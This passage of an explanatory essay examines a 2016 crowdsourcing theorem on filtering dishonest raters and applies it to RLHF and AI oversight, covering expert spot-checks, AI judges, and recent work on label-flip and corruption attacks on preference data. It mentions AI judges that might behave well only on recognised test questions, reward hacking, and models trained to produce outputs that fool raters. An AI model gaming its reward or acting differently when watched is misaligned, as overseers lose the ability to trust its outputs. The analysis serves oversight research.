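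In the 2016 setting, the same rule would also dismiss honest raters, since they make mistakes. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, found that dismissal still works if honest raters err rarely enough, because each round then dismisses a larger share of the dishonest raters than of the honest ones. Their proof requires honest raters to have an error rate below α/16 on every example, which is about 3% when half the crowd is honest. The 2016 theorem covers raters who are right three times in five, whose 40% error rate is far above this limit.

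Tolerating even rare errors requires many more labels. When the error rate is close to zero, Zeng and Shen's algorithm requires about 1/α³ labels per example, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/α for Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm. The expert still gives about 1/α answers. Both algorithms run in polynomial time if the rule can be learned efficiently from correct labels. The total number of labels grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the learned rule's error rate on new examples, but the number of expert answers does not depend on ε.

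Awasthi and colleagues themselves describe their model and that of Theorem 2 as incomparable, so this 1/ε cannot be counted as an improvement on Theorem 2's 1/ε⁴. Their model requires a learnable rule with no exceptions, which is unlikely to exist for deciding which of a million drawings is interesting. Theorem 2 assumes nothing about what makes an item good, so ratings of one item cannot be used to judge similar ones.

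### Better accuracy at a higher price

In most of this theory, a small α also limits how accurate the answer can be. When estimating the average of bell-shaped (Gaussian) data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, earlier efficient algorithms had an error of at least about √log(1/α), however much data they had. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) showed that an algorithm can reduce the error to any ε if it may return a longer list of about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates. They also proved that the list cannot be shorter, except by a constant factor in the exponent.

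Using trusted data to choose from the list makes this a semi-verified method. It needs on the order of log²(1/α)/ε⁴ trusted points, regardless of the number of dimensions. For α = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, that is about 19,000 points, ignoring constant factors. Using trusted data alone would take about 100 points per dimension, so the untrusted data start to reduce the number of trusted points needed at around 200 dimensions.

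The saving can't be achieved in practice, because with the same α and ε the list has about 10⁸³ candidates, and the amount of untrusted data required is exponential in the length of the list. Chen and colleagues call their method polynomial because they hold α and ε fixed while the number of dimensions grows. Steinhardt and colleagues likewise hold α, β and ε fixed when they call the work per rater constant.

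## What does the result say about human feedback and the oversight of AI?

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* is about crowdsourcing and never discusses AI safety. Its only link to that field is in the acknowledgments, which list a grant from the Future of Life Institute among Steinhardt's sources of funding. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies.

Steinhardt and Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on AI accidents that came out in June 2016, the same month as the preprint. It describes five problems, including scalable oversight, which arises when a designer can tell whether an AI system has done well but lacks the resources to check very often. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Asking people whether they have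 lost anything is a good check, but the robot can't ask about every object.

Amodei and colleagues cite the crowdsourcing paper once, in a list of related topics near the end. They put it under security, with other work on what an adversary can do to a machine-learning system. Their section on scalable oversight does not mention it, although two of them knew the work well.

Early reading lists on AI safety also omitted the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, did not include it among the six papers from the conference she picked as relevant to long-term safety, even though the Future of Life Institute published the list. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, an early list from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives *Concrete Problems* its top rating and includes another of Steinhardt's papers, but its sections on human oversight,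 reward design and robustness omit this one.

In *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, a call for papers for a workshop at the same conference, Steinhardt (2016) asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely at a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible. But neither the crowdsourcing paper nor *Concrete Problems* applies the theorem to that question. Doing so is an analogy that holds only as far as the theorem's assumptions do.

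### From crowds to AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model towards the outputs they prefer. The outputs correspond to the theorem's items. The raters could be paid labellers, ordinary users or other AI models acting as judges. The curator would be an expert, or a panel of experts, whose careful judgment the developer trusts but cannot apply to every output.

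Amodei and colleagues describe oversight in similar terms. Ideally, they would reward a cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Because such inspections take too long, they suggest combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick, imperfect ones. They do not consider the case the theorem covers, in which most of the quick evaluations come from liars.

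The timing of the checks is the part of the result that carries over best to AI oversight. If an expert checks a small random sample of outputs after all the judgments are in, no judge can behave well only on the outputs that will be checked. This matters for AI judges, which might recognise standard test questions. The developer does not need most of the judges to be honest, even if the dishonest ones collude.

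The rest of the algorithm is harder to transfer, because it needs a very large crowd. In the earlier example where half the raters are reliable and the tolerance is 0.1, the formula is usable only with at least 800,000 raters. A popular chatbot has that many users, but a developer is unlikely to have that many different AI judges.

With a few dozen AI judges, the developer does not need to fill in a table, because AI judgments are cheap enough for each judge to score every output. The expert's random checks can then show whose selection is best. This last step works however the judges make their mistakes, as long as the expert's scores are independent of the judges' selections and at least one selection is good.

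### Mistakes that honest judges share

A persuasive but wrong answer may fool every honest rater. Monotonicity then fails, as it did in the earlier example of a deceptive item. Adding more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the same mistaken average.

Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. If 101 such judges made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But if they are copies of one model that is always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the others, the vote is right on only 60%. The theorem's reliable fraction α is then either 1 or 0.

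Peer prediction has the same weakness, because a mistake that two judges share makes one judge's report an excellent forecast of the other's.

The expert can at least detect when every judge's selection is poor, because the outputs sampled from each selection will score low when the expert checks them. The expert then knows not to rely on the judges, but still has to find the good outputs some other way.

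### How accurate must AI judges be?

Suppose a developer asks AI judges to tell strong proposals for safety research from weak ones. In a test on 100 pairs of proposals, the AI judges agree with an expert 60% of the time, while human judges agree with the expert 75% of the time.

Each pair counts as a good item if its first proposal is the better one. If these rates held for every pair, the AI judges would have L = 5 and the human judges L = 2. A larger L means a rater separates good items from bad ones more weakly. The human judges would need to supply less than a twentieth as many ratings as the AI judges for the same guaranteed quality.

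However, the theorem requires the inequality to hold for every pair of items, and an average accuracy of 60% does not guarantee that. A model could reach 60% by being right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the pairs and 15% of the time on the rest. On the second group it would usually prefer the worse proposal, and no finite L would make it reliable with a useful ε₀. Those pairs might be the ones in which a proposal looks convincing but has a hidden flaw.

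The sample of 100 pairs in this example is also small enough that chance alone could move the result by about ten percentage points either way. A score of 60% could therefore reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 50%, which would mean the judges were only guessing, to 70%, which would give L = 2.5. That would give the developer little reason to assume that the AI judges meet the theorem's definition of a reliable rater on this task.

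### Outputs that nobody can judge

Random errors by the curator do little harm, since a larger sample averages them out. But quality is defined as the curator's average score, so a falsehood that systematically fools the curator counts as a good item, and the algorithm may fully satisfy the theorem while selecting falsehoods.

Amodei and colleagues make a similar assumption. In their version of scalable oversight, the designer knows the correct objective or can at least evaluate it, but evaluation is expensive. The theorem fits this version well. An expert who needs three hours to check a long proof or a large piece of software could make 1,000 checks in 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. A company could afford this, though it would be expensive.

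The theorem doesn't help when an expert curator couldn't tell a good output from a bad one even with unlimited time. Adding raters cannot fix this, because only the curator's scores distinguish the honest group from an equally large dishonest one. A developer could try to improve the curator's judgment, for instance with tools or AI assistance, but would need a separate argument that the assisted curator is right on average.

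### Honest people who disagree

Honest raters count as unreliable if their tastes or values differ from the curator's. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer brief answers, 30% prefer thorough ones and 10% answer at random. If the curator prefers thorough answers, the algorithm returns thorough answers, and the majority has no more influence on the choice than a large group of liars would.

The method prevents a dishonest majority from outvoting the curator, so it also prevents an honest majority from doing so. A developer wants this when filtering spam or fraud. On a contested moral or political question, though, the method would give the curator's answer and make the crowd's ratings look like support for it.

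The first stage of the algorithm, unlike the last, fills in the table without using the curator's scores. Its guarantee therefore applies to any group that makes up at least a share α of the raters and ranks the items in roughly the same way. In the example, with α set at 0.3, the completed table would contain good lists for both the brief and the thorough camps. A developer could stop there and offer different outputs to different users. Choosing a single compromise between the camps would require a rule for weighing their interests, which the theorem does not include.

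### Models that learn from the scores

The theorem is about selecting from a fixed set of items. Dishonest people may have created some of the items, but the set does not change in response to the ratings. This fits a developer who wants to keep the best tenth of a finished batch of a million outputs, perhaps as training data.

RLHF goes further, because it changes the model so that later outputs score higher. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward, since it will exploit any error in the reward that raises its score. They call this reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

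Suppose that only ten of the original million outputs would fool the honest raters. Even if all ten were among the 100,000 selected, average quality would barely change. But a model trained to get high scores might learn to produce mainly outputs of this kind. The raters' ratings of these new outputs could then be almost worthless, even though the raters themselves were no worse than before.

A developer could collect new ratings and new expert checks after each round of training, though each round would need as many as the first. The theorem would then apply to each batch separately, as long as honest raters could still tell good outputs from bad ones in that batch. This is a strong assumption, because training favours the outputs that raters overrate.

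Even for a fixed batch, the guarantee covers only average quality. A shortfall of 0.1 would allow a tenth of the selected outputs to be worthless if the rest were perfect. That may be acceptable for a collection of drawings, but not for software that controls a power station. Random checks are also a poor way to find rare failures. If 1% of the selected outputs are dangerous and the expert's sample includes 100 of them, chosen from the whole selection, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no dangerous output.

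### Corrupted preference data

Recent theoretical work on RLHF addresses dishonest feedback directly, but it usually assumes that an adversary has altered a limited share c of the data, rather than that a share of the raters is unreliable.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, studied several agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Each sample contains two records of the agents' behaviour and a label for each agent that gives its preference between them. The adversary can inspect the whole dataset and rewrite a fraction c of the samples, chosen freely, where c is below one half. The aim is to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its behaviour alone. If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour, this possible gain is nearly proportional to c. If they cover only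 the ideal solution and departures from it by one agent at a time, it grows like √c. Altering 1% of the samples could then leave a possible gain of order 0.1, ignoring other factors. More data reduces the ordinary statistical error but not the part caused by the adversary. The first two of their three algorithms are too slow to run in practice, and the third avoids this by aiming for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

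In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the adversary can only reverse labels. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as preferred, without first building a separate model of the reward. For a simple class of models, Yang and colleagues can calculate in advance how much reversing each label would affect training. If at most K labels may be wrong, their method removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. It does not identify which labels are wrong, so it also discards good data.

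Their bound limits how far the adversary can shift the gradient, which is the adjustment that training makes at each step. Take the largest gradient that a single comparison can produce as the unit. In the worst case, the bound is then

2c + c/(1 − c).

This is about 0.03 when c is 1%. When c is one half, it is 2, the largest possible distance between two average gradients, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Yang and colleagues also bound the effect on the finished model, but that bound can be loose because it divides this number by another that may be very small.

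Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let the feedback arrive during training, with one comparison in each of T rounds. An adversary sees each honest label and may reverse up to C of them in total. The learner wants to do well in the worst share a of cases, such as the worst tenth. With the other factors held fixed, its total loss compared with the best possible behaviour is at most of the order of

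√(T/a) + C/a.

When a is 1, only the average matters, and 100 reversed labels in 10,000 rounds add about as much to this bound as all the ordinary noise in the comparisons. If the worst tenth matters instead, the noise term grows about threefold and the adversary's term tenfold. If the adversary can reverse a fixed share of the labels, the loss per round does not fall to zero however long training lasts.

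In all three papers, the damage depends on the share of corrupted data. In the 2016 theorem, a curator can make the adversaries' influence as small as desired even when they control most of the crowd, although the number of ratings required rises steeply. This is possible because the algorithm can group ratings by person and use a few trusted scores.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 labellers are dishonest and everyone labels the same number of comparisons. If the developer pools the labels and discards the names, up to 70% of the data may be false, and none of the three bounds is useful. Keeping the names keeps each dishonest labeller's labels together. The 300 honest labellers then form a group with a consistent view, which a few trusted checks can help to find.

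Pooled data can become useless well before half of it is false. If honest labellers prefer the better of two outputs 60% of the time, an adversary who reverses a fifth of all labels can turn a 60–40 split into 40–60. The result looks exactly like honest data from people with the opposite preference. Yang and colleagues assume that the developer has no clean data for comparison, so their method must rely on the limit on K to rule out such an attack.

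A developer who wanted the stronger kind of protection would have to record who gave each label, collect enough labels from each person, and choose the outputs for expert review only after the labels were in. The developer would also have to make fake accounts hard to create. If fake accounts reduced the honest share of the crowd from a half to a tenth, the theorem would still apply, but each rater would have to label 125 times as many outputs.
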